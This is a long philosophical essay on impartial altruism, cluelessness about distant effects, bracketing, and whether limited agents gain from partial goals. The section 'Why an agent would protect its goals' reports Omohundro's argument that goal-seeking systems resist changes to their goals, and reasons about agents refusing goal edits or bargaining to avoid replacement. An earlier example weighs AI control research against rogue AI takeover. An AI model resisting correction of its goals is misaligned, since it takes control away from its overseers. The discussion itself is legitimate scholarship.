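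This reply is convincing as an account of what states should do together, but it is less helpful to an individual who can see that the system is failing and doesn't know what others will do about it. Suppose each of our ten helpers is about to help their own neighbour, for a total gain of 200, when they all hear of an eleventh person further away who would gain 30. If one helper goes, the total rises to 210. If all ten go, it falls to 30. If they can't communicate and all follow the same rule, the best rule is for each to go with a probability of about 4%, which raises the average total to only 202. They would do better to appoint one helper in advance to deal with emergencies. If they haven't, each has a good reason to help their own neighbour, even though the stranger would gain more.

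But that reason depends on there being only one such stranger. If there are a thousand, all of whom would gain 30, and the ten helpers choose among them at random, each helper has less than a 1% chance of picking the same stranger as another helper. Going is then worth about 29.7, compared with 20 for staying. Knowing a neighbour better added only about 2.4 in the case of meals and lifts, far less than this difference of about 9.7. Impartial helpers who could easily reach these strangers should therefore help them instead of their neighbours, even without knowing what the other helpers will do.

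## Do unknowable distant effects leave only local ones to act on?

The ten helpers knew they would do 20 units of good by helping a neighbour or 30 by helping a stranger. But the effects of help don't end with the person who receives it. A patient who recovers may have a child she wouldn't otherwise have had, and that child may have thousands of descendants. An agent that wants things to go as well as possible for everyone has to count all those descendants, but it has almost no idea how its choice will affect them.

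James Lenman turned this problem into an objection to consequentialism in 2000. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) illustrates it with the story of Johann Kühberger, a musician at the cathedral in Passau, Germany, who told his successor that he had once saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, everything that brought Kühberger to the river, including his parents' decision to have him, led to the same terrible results as the rescue. Even trivial acts can change who meets whom, and so who is born. Lenman concluded that we are clueless, meaning that we have no adequate grounds for judging which of two acts has the better consequences overall.

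"Distant" effects here are those that come late or at the end of a long chain of causes, and they need not involve people who live far away. A mosquito net may protect a child on another continent within weeks, while driving a neighbour to the hospital could still have effects in a thousand years. Cluelessness about distant effects is therefore as much a problem for helping friends as for helping strangers, and it gives no reason to favour either without a further argument.

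### One act with several possible verdicts

Suppose an act does 10 units of good nearby, and the only alternative, doing nothing, is worth 0. The agent thinks the act's remote effects are equally likely to add a million units of good or subtract a million. Those effects have an expected value of zero, so the act's total expected value is 10 and the agent should do it. Hilary Greaves argued in 2016 that many everyday cases are like this. If I help someone across the road, I may change who is born, but for any good result this could have, I have just as much reason to expect it from *not* helping. She called this simple cluelessness and thought it harmless.

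But if the chance that the remote effects are good falls only slightly, from 50% to 49.99945%, their expected value falls to −11. The act is then worth −1 overall, so the agent should do nothing, even though it knows hardly more about the remote effects than before.

In other cases the evidence may be too poor or too mixed to justify any single probability. Many philosophers think that an agent should then have imprecise credences, represented by a set of probability functions. Each function gives the remote effects a different expected value, and the agent ranks one act above another only if all the functions agree. The verdict on our act depends on how far the functions spread:

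| Expected value of the remote effects | Expected value of the act | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Act |
| −11 | −1 | Do nothing |
| −5 to 1,000 | 5 to 1,010 | Act |
| −1,000 to 1,000 | −990 to 1,010 | Neither ranks above the other |

In these cases, the agent never ignores remote effects just because they are obscure. It may give little weight to a noisy estimate of them, as a patient agent does when it seems to discount distant rewards. It then relies on its prior expectation instead, which need not be zero and could be −11, for example.

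The last verdict isn't a tie. If two acts were exactly equal in value, adding one unit of nearby good to either would settle the choice. Here the nearby good could rise from 10 to 900 and the functions would still rank the acts differently.

However, wide ranges don't always prevent a ranking. If the agent can help its neighbour in two ways, worth 10 and 8, and the remote effects are the same for both, then each act might be worth anything from about −1,000 to 1,000. But the first is better by 2 under every function, so the agent should choose it. The agent is clueless about which act is better only if it doesn't know how their remote effects differ.

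### Nets or wishes

Mogensen argues that even a choice between two well-known charities is like the case in the last row of the table. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children, for about $7,500 each on average. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes insecticide-treated nets. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it costs between $757 and $3,197 to achieve an outcome as good as preventing the death of a child under five by distributing nets. Peter Singer concluded that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, should prefer nets, since saving a life is better than granting a wish.

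Mogensen replies that this is true only if all else is equal. When fewer children die, the population may grow, though parents may also have fewer children, and studies differ on whether this offsets the lives saved. A larger population may strain natural resources, but it may also produce more inventions. Any of these changes could slightly alter the probability of human extinction. If a trillion people would live in the future unless humanity went extinct, changing that probability by one in a billion would change the expected number of future lives by 1,000, far more than most donors could save with nets.

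The agent has specific reasons to expect good effects and specific reasons to expect bad ones, and it doesn't know how to weigh them, so these effects don't cancel out like those of helping someone across the road. Greaves called this complex cluelessness and suggested that imprecise credences might be the right response to it. Mogensen adds a decision rule called maximality, under which an agent may choose any act unless some alternative has a higher expected value according to *every* credence function in its set. He thinks it plausible that Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value according to at least one reasonable function. If so, an agent that cares equally about everyone may give to either charity.

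Maximality has the odd result that an agent may turn down a certain gain. Suppose an agent's credence that it will rain ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. One bet pays 15 if it stays dry and loses 10 if it rains, while another pays 15 if it rains and loses 10 if it stays dry. The first bet has an expected value of between −5 and 12.5 and the second of between −7.5 and 10, so the agent may decline each. But if it accepted both, it would be certain to gain 5. Mogensen knows of this problem but thinks the alternative rules are no better. Under one of them, an agent judges every act by its lowest expected value. In our earlier example, the agent would then compare −990 with 0 and do nothing, and Mogensen doubts that rationality can require such pessimism.

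He also concedes that he can't prove a rational agent's functions must spread widely enough to favour both charities. He relies on the intuition that they do, and thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who denies this.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

The set of functions still seems to require a list of possible outcomes, and no limited agent has a complete one. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that this makes our cluelessness much worse. We can think only about broad categories of outcome, each covering countless different futures, and a "catch-all" for everything that hasn't occurred to us. He proposes that an agent should calculate each strategy's expected value under every reasonable way of filling in these categories. One strategy is then better than another only if its expected value is higher under all of them.

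His example is research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad goals. Suppose this research lowers the probability that rogue AIs take over the future by 2 percentage points. In one of his calculations, it raises the probability that benevolent humans end up in control by 1 point, malevolent humans by 0.1 and anything else by 0.9. If these four futures are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0, the research changes the expected value of the future by

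−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058

If the future under benevolent humans is worth only 0.2, the result is −0.0122. The research does good only if that future is worth more than 1.42, about twice as much as the one run by rogue AIs. DiGiovanni says he made these numbers up and that nobody has the evidence to narrow them down. The research might even increase the chance of a takeover, for example by making AI companies complacent.

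DiGiovanni points out that we tend to notice ideas that interest us, that our friends discuss or that make our favourite projects look good. We know that this biases our sample of possibilities, but not how much or in which direction, so an agent can't safely assume that the possibilities it hasn't thought of resemble those it has.

*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out the argument as three premises. The normative premise is that, to prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, we need some reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves would assign the first a higher expected value. The conceptual premise is that we can't have such a reason if our understanding of the acts' consequences is too coarse. The empirical premise is that our understanding is this coarse for any two acts. It follows that we have no impartial grounds for preferring any act to any other. DiGiovanni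 does not conclude that nothing we do matters, because we may also care about honesty or compassion, which can guide us even if impartial altruism cannot.

### Can the agent go with its best guess?

William MacAskill thinks the effects we can't foresee cancel out in expectation, so we can compare just the ones we can estimate. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether those effects favour an action or count against it is different from having equally strong reasons on both sides. For instance, if we discovered a new way nets might do harm, we would have to revise our beliefs about the possibilities we still hadn't discovered. In a comment on DiGiovanni's summary, Robi Rahman replies that if discoveries carry information about our biases, we should use it to correct our estimates. DiGiovanni responds that the information points in several directions and it is unclear how to combine it.

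Another reply, from Gregory Lewis, is that our guesses don't need to be good. Forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, and he thinks similar reasoning should make our guesses about the effects of our acts at least slightly better than nothing. DiGiovanni objects that we have no direct evidence that guesses about *all* the consequences of an act track the truth.

Even if Lewis is right, his reply wouldn't make an agent concentrate on local effects. Suppose again that the remote effects will be either a million units good or a million units bad, and that the agent has a hunch that they will be bad. If such hunches are correct 50.001% of the time, the expected value of the remote effects is −20, which outweighs the 10 units of nearby good. An agent that trusted its best guesses would spend much of its time following faint hunches about the distant future.

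Richard Ngo replies that limited agents like us also lack precise models and overlook possibilities in ordinary life, yet we aren't clueless about everyday decisions. DiGiovanni accepts that everyday decisions differ only in degree from trying to promote everyone's good. But he thinks we become clueless once a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, and that promoting everyone's good is well past that point. Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, doubts that this point is clear enough to separate the two cases, and argues that somebody could be justified in trusting their best guess in at least some contrived situations. If DiGiovanni is right, the agent's impartiality is part of what makes it clueless. The doctor on the night ward has plenty of evidence about how to help her patients this week, but very little about how to help everyone who will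 ever live.

### Objections to the argument's rules

In August 2026 an online forum for effective altruists held an essay competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the winner, Elliott Thornley, accepted imprecise credences but denied that they leave every act on a par. For example, suppose an agent has two probability functions. Act A is worth 10 on the first and 0 on the second, act B is worth 0 and 10, and act C is worth 4 on both. Neither A nor B beats C on both functions, so maximality permits C. But tossing a coin between A and B has an expected value of 5 on both, so the agent has a reason to prefer the coin toss to C.

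This is a serious objection to the claim that no preference is *ever* justified, but it doesn't help the agent choose between A and B. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, thought the argument was neat, but it didn't change his mind about cluelessness. Under Thornley's rule, an agent chooses an act that is best on at least one function, and Clifton pointed out that such an act may look terrible on others.

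Magnus Vinding, who came joint second, objected that under maximality a single function that ranks two acts differently from the rest is enough to overturn their ranking. He suggested using degrees of preference instead. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two acts' ranges of expected value by half the ranges' combined width. In our example, the act's range has a midpoint of 10 and a half-width of 1,000, and doing nothing is worth exactly 0, so the act is preferable to degree 10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.01.

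The formula is weak because the ends of the range are guesses, and Clifton thought them hopelessly vague. If the remote effects could be as bad as −1,030 instead of −1,000, the act's midpoint falls to −5 and the formula ranks doing nothing higher.

The normative premise need not ask too much of a limited agent, because the idealised agent need not know more than the limited one. Clifton, whose similar idea DiGiovanni cites, gives the idealised agent our evidence and only better reasoning. In Jackson's example, the doctor, Jill, was right to give drug A, though she knew that anyone who could tell drugs B and C apart would choose one of those. An idealised agent with her evidence would not know which drug was the cure either.

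We can make the case harder by supposing that B cures the patient if some remote digit of π is even and kills him if it is odd, while C does the reverse. An ideal reasoner would work out the digit and never choose A. Jill can still satisfy the premise by averaging the values that such a reasoner might assign, which favours drug A as before. So the premise allows for limited reasoning, provided the agent has some basis for averaging. DiGiovanni admits that it isn't clear exactly what an expectation over those values means.

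A better way to reject the premise is to deny that impartiality requires counting every consequence. The swap test requires an agent to give everyone's good the same weight, but doesn't specify how much of the future the agent must examine. Perhaps an agent could set aside the effects it can't assess and still be impartial about the rest. DiGiovanni's main worry about this is that any way of grouping the effects we can weigh up seems arbitrary.

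### Bracketing

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, try to provide a principled way of doing this, which they call bracketing. They illustrate it with Mogensen's two charities and three beneficiaries: a child whom nets would save, a child whose wish the donor could grant, and future generations. If the world's resources run out, future generations lose 100. Otherwise they gain 50. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 if the donor pays for a wish, and let us say that it is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 if the donor pays for nets. (Kollin and colleagues use 0.3 to 0.8, but on those numbers nets are never better for future generations, so the donor isn't clueless about what is best for them.) The expected values are:

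| | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | Future generations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nets** | 10 | 0 | −70 to 20 | −60 to 30 |
| **Wish** | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The totals leave open which gift is better only because the donor can't tell which is better for future generations. If the donor leaves out the effects on future generations, nets are better by 10 to 1.

In *bottom-up* bracketing, the agent considers the beneficiaries one at a time, leaves out those for whom they can't tell which act is better, and adds up the expected values for the rest. In *top-down* bracketing, the agent instead finds the largest groups for which they can tell which act is better in total, and ranks one act above another if the first is better for at least one of these groups and worse for none. Here both versions leave out only future generations, so both favour nets.

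They can disagree when the agent is clueless about several people separately but not about the group. Suppose one act gives Ann 1 and also gives 10 to either Ben or Cora, depending on a fact the agent has no evidence about. The other act gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Ben and Cora would miss out under the first. The second act is certain to do more good in total, 20 units compared with 11. But the agent can't tell which act is better for Ben or for Cora, so bottom-up bracketing leaves them both out and chooses the first act because it is better for Ann.

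Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because it avoids this result. An essay that shared second place in the competition defended the bottom-up version, arguing that our reasons to help come from individual people. Ann has a complaint against the second act, while neither Ben nor Cora has a clear complaint against the first. This may be a good account of what we owe to each person, but it's hard to accept for an agent with an impartial value function, because the agent would be choosing an outcome it knows to be worse.

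Top-down bracketing is also much more demanding for a limited agent. With 30 beneficiaries, the bottom-up version requires making 30 separate comparisons and adding up the results, while the top-down version may require searching more than a billion possible groups. An agent could save effort by treating many people as a single unit, but the verdict can then depend on how the agent groups them.

Suppose nets are better than the wish by 1 to 500 for people in the next century and worse by 1 to 500 for everyone after that, and the two amounts can vary independently. If the agent treats all these people as one group, the difference between the acts ranges from −499 to 499, so both versions of bracketing leave the group out and favour nets. If it treats them as two groups, neither version gives a verdict, because nets are clearly better for one group and clearly worse for the other. Clifton and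 DiGiovanni both doubt that the best-motivated forms of bracketing would guide our choices in practice, since we may be able to identify some future people who would gain from an act and others who would lose.

### The value pump

Bracketing can also rank acts in a circle. Kollin and colleagues give an example with two people and a fact about which the agent has no evidence at all:

| | If the fact is true: first person, second person | If it is false: first person, second person |
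|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 2 | 2, 10 |
| **B** | 1, 20 | 1, 2 |
| **C** | 0, 10 | 0, 20 |

When the agent compares A with B, it can't tell which is better for the second person, so it leaves that person out and prefers A. For the same reason, it prefers B to C. But C is certain to be better than A for the second person, by more than the first person would lose, so the agent counts both people and prefers C to A.

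Critics say that such an agent will give up value for nothing. Suppose the agent has A and can exchange it for a slightly worse version, A−. If it refuses, it can exchange A for B, and if it refuses again, for C. Reasoning backwards, it expects to take C at the last step, so at the second step it would choose B over C. Its first choice is therefore between A− and B, and it takes A−, even though it could have kept A.

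Kollin and colleagues reply by changing how the agent plans. Before bracketing anyone, the agent rejects every plan whose expected total for everyone is lower than another plan's on every probability function. This rules out keeping A to the end and taking A−, because C is better than both. That leaves B and C. The agent then brackets the second person and chooses B.

This prevents the agent from ending up with A−, but it sometimes requires the agent to choose against its own pairwise ranking, since bracketing ranks A− above B when comparing only those two. Kollin and colleagues accept this because they give precedence to the expected totals for everyone. They are less sure about cases in which the agent can gather evidence. Their rule may not always require the agent to gather evidence that would let it count more people, even when it clearly should.

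### Why bracketing favours nearer effects

Bracketing sets aside the effects an agent is clueless about, whether they are near or distant in time. An agent could be clueless about what a political campaign will do next year and fairly sure that nuclear waste will still be dangerous in 500 years. Under bracketing, it should set aside the campaign's effects and count those of the waste. But Kollin and colleagues think we generally know much less about later effects, so they conclude that bracketing supports "neartermism", the view that the best acts are best because of their more immediate effects.

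Greaves and MacAskill have argued that what matters most about our acts is their effect on the far future, and that reasonable imprecision in our probabilities doesn't change this. They doubt, for example, that on any reasonable probability function the expected number of lives saved by efforts to reduce the risks from AI is as low as 0.001 per $100. Kollin and colleagues find this overconfident, because efforts to reduce such risks can backfire. Reducing nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone make a biological weapon. Kollin and colleagues' case for neartermism is only as strong as this pessimism about what we can know. If we had good evidence that an act would make human extinction less likely, and that this would be good, bracketing would require us to count that effect.

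### Is this partiality?

A reader of *Bracketing cluelessness*, an informal overview of the paper, complained that bracketing solves the problem by ignoring it. An impartial agent might object similarly, because it gives up a great deal if it disregards most of the people its acts will affect.

However, bracketing doesn't favour anyone because of their relation to the agent. If a person in the distant future swapped places with a person alive today, and the agent's evidence about them swapped too, the agent would count the first person and leave out the second. In the example, the donor buys nets for a child they will never meet, and would still do so if the other child were their own. The agent still helps present people more than future people with equal claims, so its conduct is partial in a way, but its final goal isn't.

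It is harder to say whether bracketing is a partial procedure. The doctor with her own list of patients could justify the list by showing that all the patients did better, but nobody can justify bracketing this way, because the agent is clueless about whether it leads to better results for everyone. Kollin and colleagues instead justify it by how well its verdicts fit our intuitions, and say we can understand it as a theory of which acts we should choose, not of which are better.

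Without bracketing, cluelessness might give an agent *permission* to favour those near it. If impartial considerations never rank one act above another, they permit spending all one's time on one's children, but they equally permit ignoring them. Any reason to favour one's children has to come from love, duty or some other value. Such values may not escape cluelessness entirely. A competition judge quoted in *Announcing cluelessness critiques competition* pointed out that on any plausible moral view we should save two drowning children rather than one, other things being equal, and that we need to explain how a view can imply this without reintroducing cluelessness.

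### Rules of thumb for clueless agents

David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen argued in 2020 that clueless agents can rationally use heuristics that simplify or ignore the long-term effects of their acts. Unlike bracketing, this leaves the standard for judging acts unchanged. Distant effects still matter just as much, but a limited agent may have good reason to use a decision procedure that doesn't consider them. This fits Thorstad's view that we should assess ways of deliberating separately from the acts they lead to.

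They also criticised imprecise credences as a model of cluelessness, partly because the decision rules used with them permit too much. Kollin and colleagues answer that intuitions about how to choose are a poor test of whether a model correctly describes an agent's beliefs.

DiGiovanni objects that an agent using heuristics needs some reason to believe that they track the expected consequences of its acts. The charity worker who considered only people within five miles could check her rule by occasionally visiting someone further away. But an agent that considers only the next ten years can't check whether its rule leads to better results over the next ten thousand.

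Using the rule many times doesn't necessarily help. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 choices like the one at the start, each with 10 units of nearby good at stake. Always acting will do 5,000 more units of nearby good than tossing a coin each time. If the remote effects are as likely to be good as bad in every case, their expected difference is zero, and the rule is clearly better than the coin. But if the acts all affect the distant future in the same unknown way, as saving lives might through population growth, the remote difference between the two policies could be anything from −500,000 to 500,000, and the agent is as clueless about the rule as it was about a single act.

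Heuristics are easier to defend when the alternative is more thinking. If an agent spent an hour thinking about the distant future and its range was still −1,000 to 1,000, it would have lost an hour in which it could have helped somebody, and it still couldn't rank the acts. This is a reason not to spend the hour that way, but it doesn't favour any particular act. It also assumes that the remote effects of how the agent uses the hour, such as those of helping somebody instead, don't matter to the comparison.

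## Can local methods turn into partial final goals?

None of the methods so far requires an agent to care less about anyone. The charity worker can drop her five-mile limit if she learns of greater need further away, and a donor who sets aside future generations would count them again if the evidence improved. A stronger claim is that an agent's limits can give it a partial final goal, so that it values a neighbour's good above a stranger's for its own sake. The agent might change what it cares about, or natural selection or a designer might have given it goals that suit its limits.

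### Choosing to put someone first

In 1984 the philosopher Peter Railton described a "sophisticated consequentialist", someone who is committed to living in whatever way does most good, but not to deciding what to do by working out what does most good. His example is Juan, whose wife Linda lives in another city. When she sounds unhappy, Juan makes an extra trip to see her, though the fare might do more good if given to a charity that digs wells. He goes because he loves her, but he would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible. Railton accepts that the trip may be the wrong act by consequentialist standards, even if it comes from the character Juan ought to have.

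Derek Parfit reached a similar conclusion in *Reasons and Persons*, published the same year. His character Clare gives her child a benefit when she could have given a stranger a much greater one. She chooses as Bloggs did, but Parfit adds that her love for her child may be part of the best set of motives she could have. If so, losing that love would make things worse overall, and she acts wrongly from motives that she would be wrong to give up. Parfit calls a theory indirectly self-defeating if people achieve its aims less well by trying to achieve them. He didn't think this made a theory false, because under the theory, people should then acquire other motives.

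Suppose an agent will face 100 ordinary choices between helping a friend and helping a stranger. The friend would gain 20 each time. The stranger would gain 18 in 90 of the choices and 30 in the other ten. The agent will also face one emergency, in which a stranger would gain 500 and the friend 20. The friend gains another 200 in security from knowing that the agent puts her first, and she doesn't mind an exception for emergencies.

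| Agent's motives | Ordinary choices | Emergency | Friend's security | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial every time | 2,100 | 500 | 0 | 2,600 |
| Friend first, except in emergencies | 2,000 | 500 | 200 | 2,700 |
| Friend first, always | 2,000 | 20 | 200 | 2,220 |

Juan resembles the agent in the middle row. He has a partial final goal, because he values Linda's good for its own sake and gives it more weight than a stranger's. But he also has an impartial commitment that can overrule that goal.

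The middle row comes out best only because the friend's security is worth more than the 100 that the agent loses in ordinary choices. Limits on thinking could produce the same advantage. Suppose the friend gained nothing from the agent's loyalty, but the agent lost 2 each time it found out what the stranger would gain. Putting the friend first would then avoid a loss of 200. But the agent wouldn't need to love the friend to avoid that loss, because a rule of helping the friend without asking about the stranger would do the same, and that rule is only a partial procedure. A partial goal has an advantage over the rule if the friend cares about the agent's motives, or if the agent wouldn't stick to the rule without affection.

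Michael Smith's version of this idea, in *Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, is about whole populations whose members give up their own projects for the general good. Whether this would make the world worse depends on how many people do it. Suppose there are 100 people, and each person's projects are worth a total of 50 units of good to them. They could give these up to help people in need. The first 30 to do so would meet the most urgent needs and do 80 units of good each, while the rest would do 20 each. If all 100 give up their projects, they do 3,800 units of good and lose 5,000, a net loss of 1,200. If only 30 do, they do 2,400 and lose 1,500, a net gain of 900.

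It could be self-defeating for everyone to devote themselves to the general good, even if the world would be better with more such devotion than it has now. An agent that sees many urgent needs and few people meeting them can't excuse itself from helping by pointing out what would happen if everyone were that devoted.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

An agent with impartial goals usually has a good reason not to make itself partial. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that goal-seeking systems will tend to protect their goals from change, with a few exceptions. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If somebody tries to make it value checkers as well, it will resist, because it judges the change by its present goal and would play less chess afterwards.

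An impartial agent would judge a pill that doubled its concern for its sister in the same way. After taking the pill, the agent would help its sister gain 20 rather than help a stranger gain 35, because it would count her gain as 40. By its present standard, that choice loses 15, so it has a reason to refuse the pill.

We can state the comparison more generally. Let W(g) be the expected impartial value of everything that would happen if the agent had the final goal g, let v be its present impartial goal, and let k be the cost of changing. The agent should adopt g only if

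W(g) − k > W(v)

If an agent's goals affect the world only through what it does, and an agent with goal v always finds the best act without using time or other resources, then no other goal g can do better than v. A change of goals can therefore help only if one of these conditions fails. The first fails when the agent's goals affect others directly, as when a friend gains security from the agent's loyalty, or a blackmailer gives up because he can see that his victim would now hate to give in. The second fails when an agent pursues v badly because it lacks information or time.

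*Rational agents have universal drives* also describes agents that change their goals under pressure. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products. A defeated army might accept goals that preserve some of its old ones if it would otherwise be destroyed. By the same reasoning, an impartial agent might agree to care more about its employer's customers if the employer would otherwise replace it with an agent that didn't care about strangers at all.

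The tendency to protect goals also makes a change hard to undo. Once an agent has a partial goal, it will judge any proposal to remove that goal by the goal itself. Suppose that giving its friends extra weight would add 100 units of impartial value a year while the agent is badly informed, but lose 300 a year once it has better information. If the agent can't change back, the change is worth making only if the poor information lasts for more than three-quarters of the time it will be acting. If it can change back, a single year of poor information may be enough to justify the change. Juan's impartial commitment gives him a reason to change back, though he may find it hard to love Linda less.

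An agent can also revise its values without becoming more partial. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) studies agents that don't yet know exactly what they value. In its example, an arborist and a baker want the same rare orange, until they realise that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. London and Mohseni prove that, under fairly general conditions, an agent should expect to gain from refining its values before acting.

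For example, an agent might value "helping at the hospital" at 10 and an alternative at 11. On reflection, it finds two ways to help at the hospital, one worth 14 and the other 6. Their average is still 10, but the agent can now choose the one worth 14. London and Mohseni distinguish this from a transformation of preferences, because the agent is only making its existing commitments more precise. An agent that starts with equal concern for everyone could refine its values many times without giving its sister extra weight.

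### Tastes that correct bad judgement

People mostly don't choose what they love. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why natural selection gave us desires for food and sex instead of giving us a single desire for successful descendants and leaving us to work out the means. They answer that we would work out the means badly. An agent that understood the world perfectly would do best with the single desire, but an agent that makes mistakes does better if it also enjoys some of the acts that usually lead to descendants.

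In their model, an agent can accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. Let Δ be the amount by which accepting raises the true probability of success, and δ the agent's estimate of Δ. A success is worth 1 to the agent, and accepting gives it an extra utility y, which represents a taste for the act itself. The agent accepts whenever δ + y is above zero. Samuelson and Swinkels show that the best taste satisfies

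E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

This means that when the agent is undecided between accepting and rejecting, the two should actually be equally good on average. If the agent is already right in the cases where it estimates no difference, the best y is zero.

In one of their examples, the probability of success after rejecting is always 1/3, but the agent doesn't know this and relies on a signal that is pure noise. The probability after accepting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent sees it exactly. An agent with no taste for accepting succeeds 50% of the time. The best taste is y = 1/3, which raises its success rate to about 52.5%. An agent that knew both probabilities would succeed about 55.6% of the time, so the taste makes up almost half of the shortfall caused by not knowing.

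Samuelson and Swinkels think it is much harder for evolution to improve the agent's beliefs than to change its tastes. Selection can easily favour people who like carrots slightly more, but it would have to build a very complicated brain to give them inborn knowledge of vitamin A. Their results depend on this assumption. In the model, the agent has to interpret all its signals by the same rule, however reliable each one is. If it could use the correct rule for each signal, it would need no taste for any particular act.

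To apply the model to favouritism, let δ be how much more an agent thinks its neighbour would gain from help than a stranger would, and suppose the true difference is on average 2 + 0.5δ. When the agent thinks the stranger would gain 4 more, the two would on average gain the same. A process that selected agents for the total good they did would therefore add 4 to the value the agent places on helping its neighbour. If δ is typically 10, the true difference is typically 7, so the agent overestimates its neighbour's advantage in most cases. It should still place the extra value on helping her, because this changes its choice only when it thinks the stranger would gain slightly more, and in those cases it underestimates the neighbour's advantage.

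If the true difference were −2 + 0.5δ, the same process would give the agent an extra preference for helping strangers. So poor information can justify a partial goal, but which people the goal favours depends on the agent's mistakes.

Samuelson and Swinkels also explain why temptation is stronger when its object is present. Suppose their agent judges well whether a hunting trip is too dangerous, but judges badly whether to eat a steak that is already in front of it. The agent then does best if it likes steak moderately and also dislikes leaving one uneaten, since the dislike affects only the decision about eating.

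A similar mechanism might explain why it is harder to walk past someone in distress than to ignore an appeal from abroad. Suppose agents judge distant appeals quite well, so an extra taste for helping of 1 is enough to correct their errors. When the person is in front of them, they are too quick to find excuses and need an extra taste of 5. A taste of 1 for helping anyone, plus a loss of 4 for leaving someone in sight without help, would correct both errors. The agent would then have a final goal that favours people it can see, whether or not it knows them.

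However, natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which isn't an impartial goal. It would therefore favour concern for one's own children even in agents that made no mistakes. The model explains why we love our children instead of calculating how to spread our genes, but it doesn't show that evolution would have made us impartial if we had known more.

### Happiness as a measuring instrument

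Even an agent that predicts the results of its acts perfectly may be unable to feel small differences between those results. Rayo and Becker's *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2005) treats happiness as an instrument for comparing options, with two defects. Happiness has a highest and a lowest level, set at 1 and 0, and the agent can't rank two options whose expected happiness differs by less than some small amount.

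Suppose that amount is 0.01, and an agent is choosing where to collect fruit. The harvest varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 kilogram. If happiness rose evenly over a range of 20 kilograms, the agent couldn't tell two places apart unless their average harvests differed by at least 0.2 kilograms. If happiness instead jumped from 0 to 1 at the best place's average harvest, the agent could notice a difference as small as about 0.025 kilograms. Rayo and Becker prove that such a jump is the best design when the smallest noticeable difference in happiness is very small. The jump should move as circumstances change, so people get used to good fortune and compare themselves with others.

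Rayo and Becker assume, without deriving it, that evolution made us pursue the welfare of friends and kin, along with wealth, health and sex. But their model suggests one reason for our happiness to depend on the welfare of only a few people. Imagine that an agent's happiness depended on the total welfare of 1,000 people, each of whose welfare varies independently by chance with a standard deviation of 10. The total would have a standard deviation of about 316, and even with the jump in the best place, the agent couldn't feel the difference between two acts unless one did about 8 more units of good. If its happiness depended on only ten people, it could feel a difference of about 0.8. An agent choosing between meals worth 20 and lifts worth 24 could therefore feel which was better if its happiness depended on ten people, but not if it depended on 1,000.

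This gives an agent with coarse feelings a reason to care about few people, provided its feelings alone guide its choices. An agent that could calculate that 24 is more than 20 wouldn't need to feel the difference. Moving the reference point can also remove some of the noise without narrowing the agent's concern. In Rayo and Becker's model, comparing yourself with your peers cancels out whatever affects everyone alike, such as a bad season for fruit.

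### Giving an agent a different goal from its designer's

Singh, Lewis and colleagues use the same evolutionary idea to study artificial agents in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act in ways that earn more of a numerical reward, which its designer specifies. Designers normally reward exactly what they want, but an agent that can't plan or remember well may achieve more of it if it is rewarded for something else.

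Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this with a simulated bird searching for worms in three dead-end corridors. There is one worm at a time, at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird looks a fixed number of moves ahead and picks the move it expects to bring the most reward. From the worst starting point, it has to look eight moves ahead to see that it can reach the worm. If it can't look that far, all its moves may seem equally good, and it chooses one at random.

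Sorg and colleagues then gave the bird a second reward, for doing things it hadn't done recently. If c is the number of steps since the bird last made the same move from the same place, this reward is proportional to 1 − 1/c, which is 0 after one step and 0.9 after ten. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, they searched for the mixture of the two rewards that led the bird to eat the most worms, and averaged the results over 200 trials of 200,000 steps.

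At depth 0 the bird doesn't plan, so the reward makes no difference. At depths of 8 or more it plans perfectly, and no internal reward can improve on rewarding it only for eating. At depths in between, the mixed reward helped a great deal. In some cases, a bird with the mixed reward did at least as well as one that looked two moves further ahead but was rewarded only for eating.

Two further experiments gave the bird unlimited planning depth but limited it in other ways. In one, it couldn't see the worm until it reached it, and couldn't remember where it had already looked. In the other, there was a dark room in which it couldn't tell two squares apart. The table shows the average number of worms eaten per 1,000 steps:

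| Bird | Can't see the worm | Dark room |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.009 | 13.8 |
| Best internal reward | 74.5 | 89.5 |
| Benchmark | 115.3 | 90.3 |

In the first case, the benchmark is a bird that keeps track of where it has looked, and the best internal reward gave novelty almost seven times as much weight as food. In the second, the benchmark is the best bird that avoids the dark room. The best internal reward there penalised the bird for entering places where its predictions kept failing, so it learned to walk around the room. The bird rewarded only for eating kept entering the room expecting to come out on the other side, and kept leaving on the side where it had entered.

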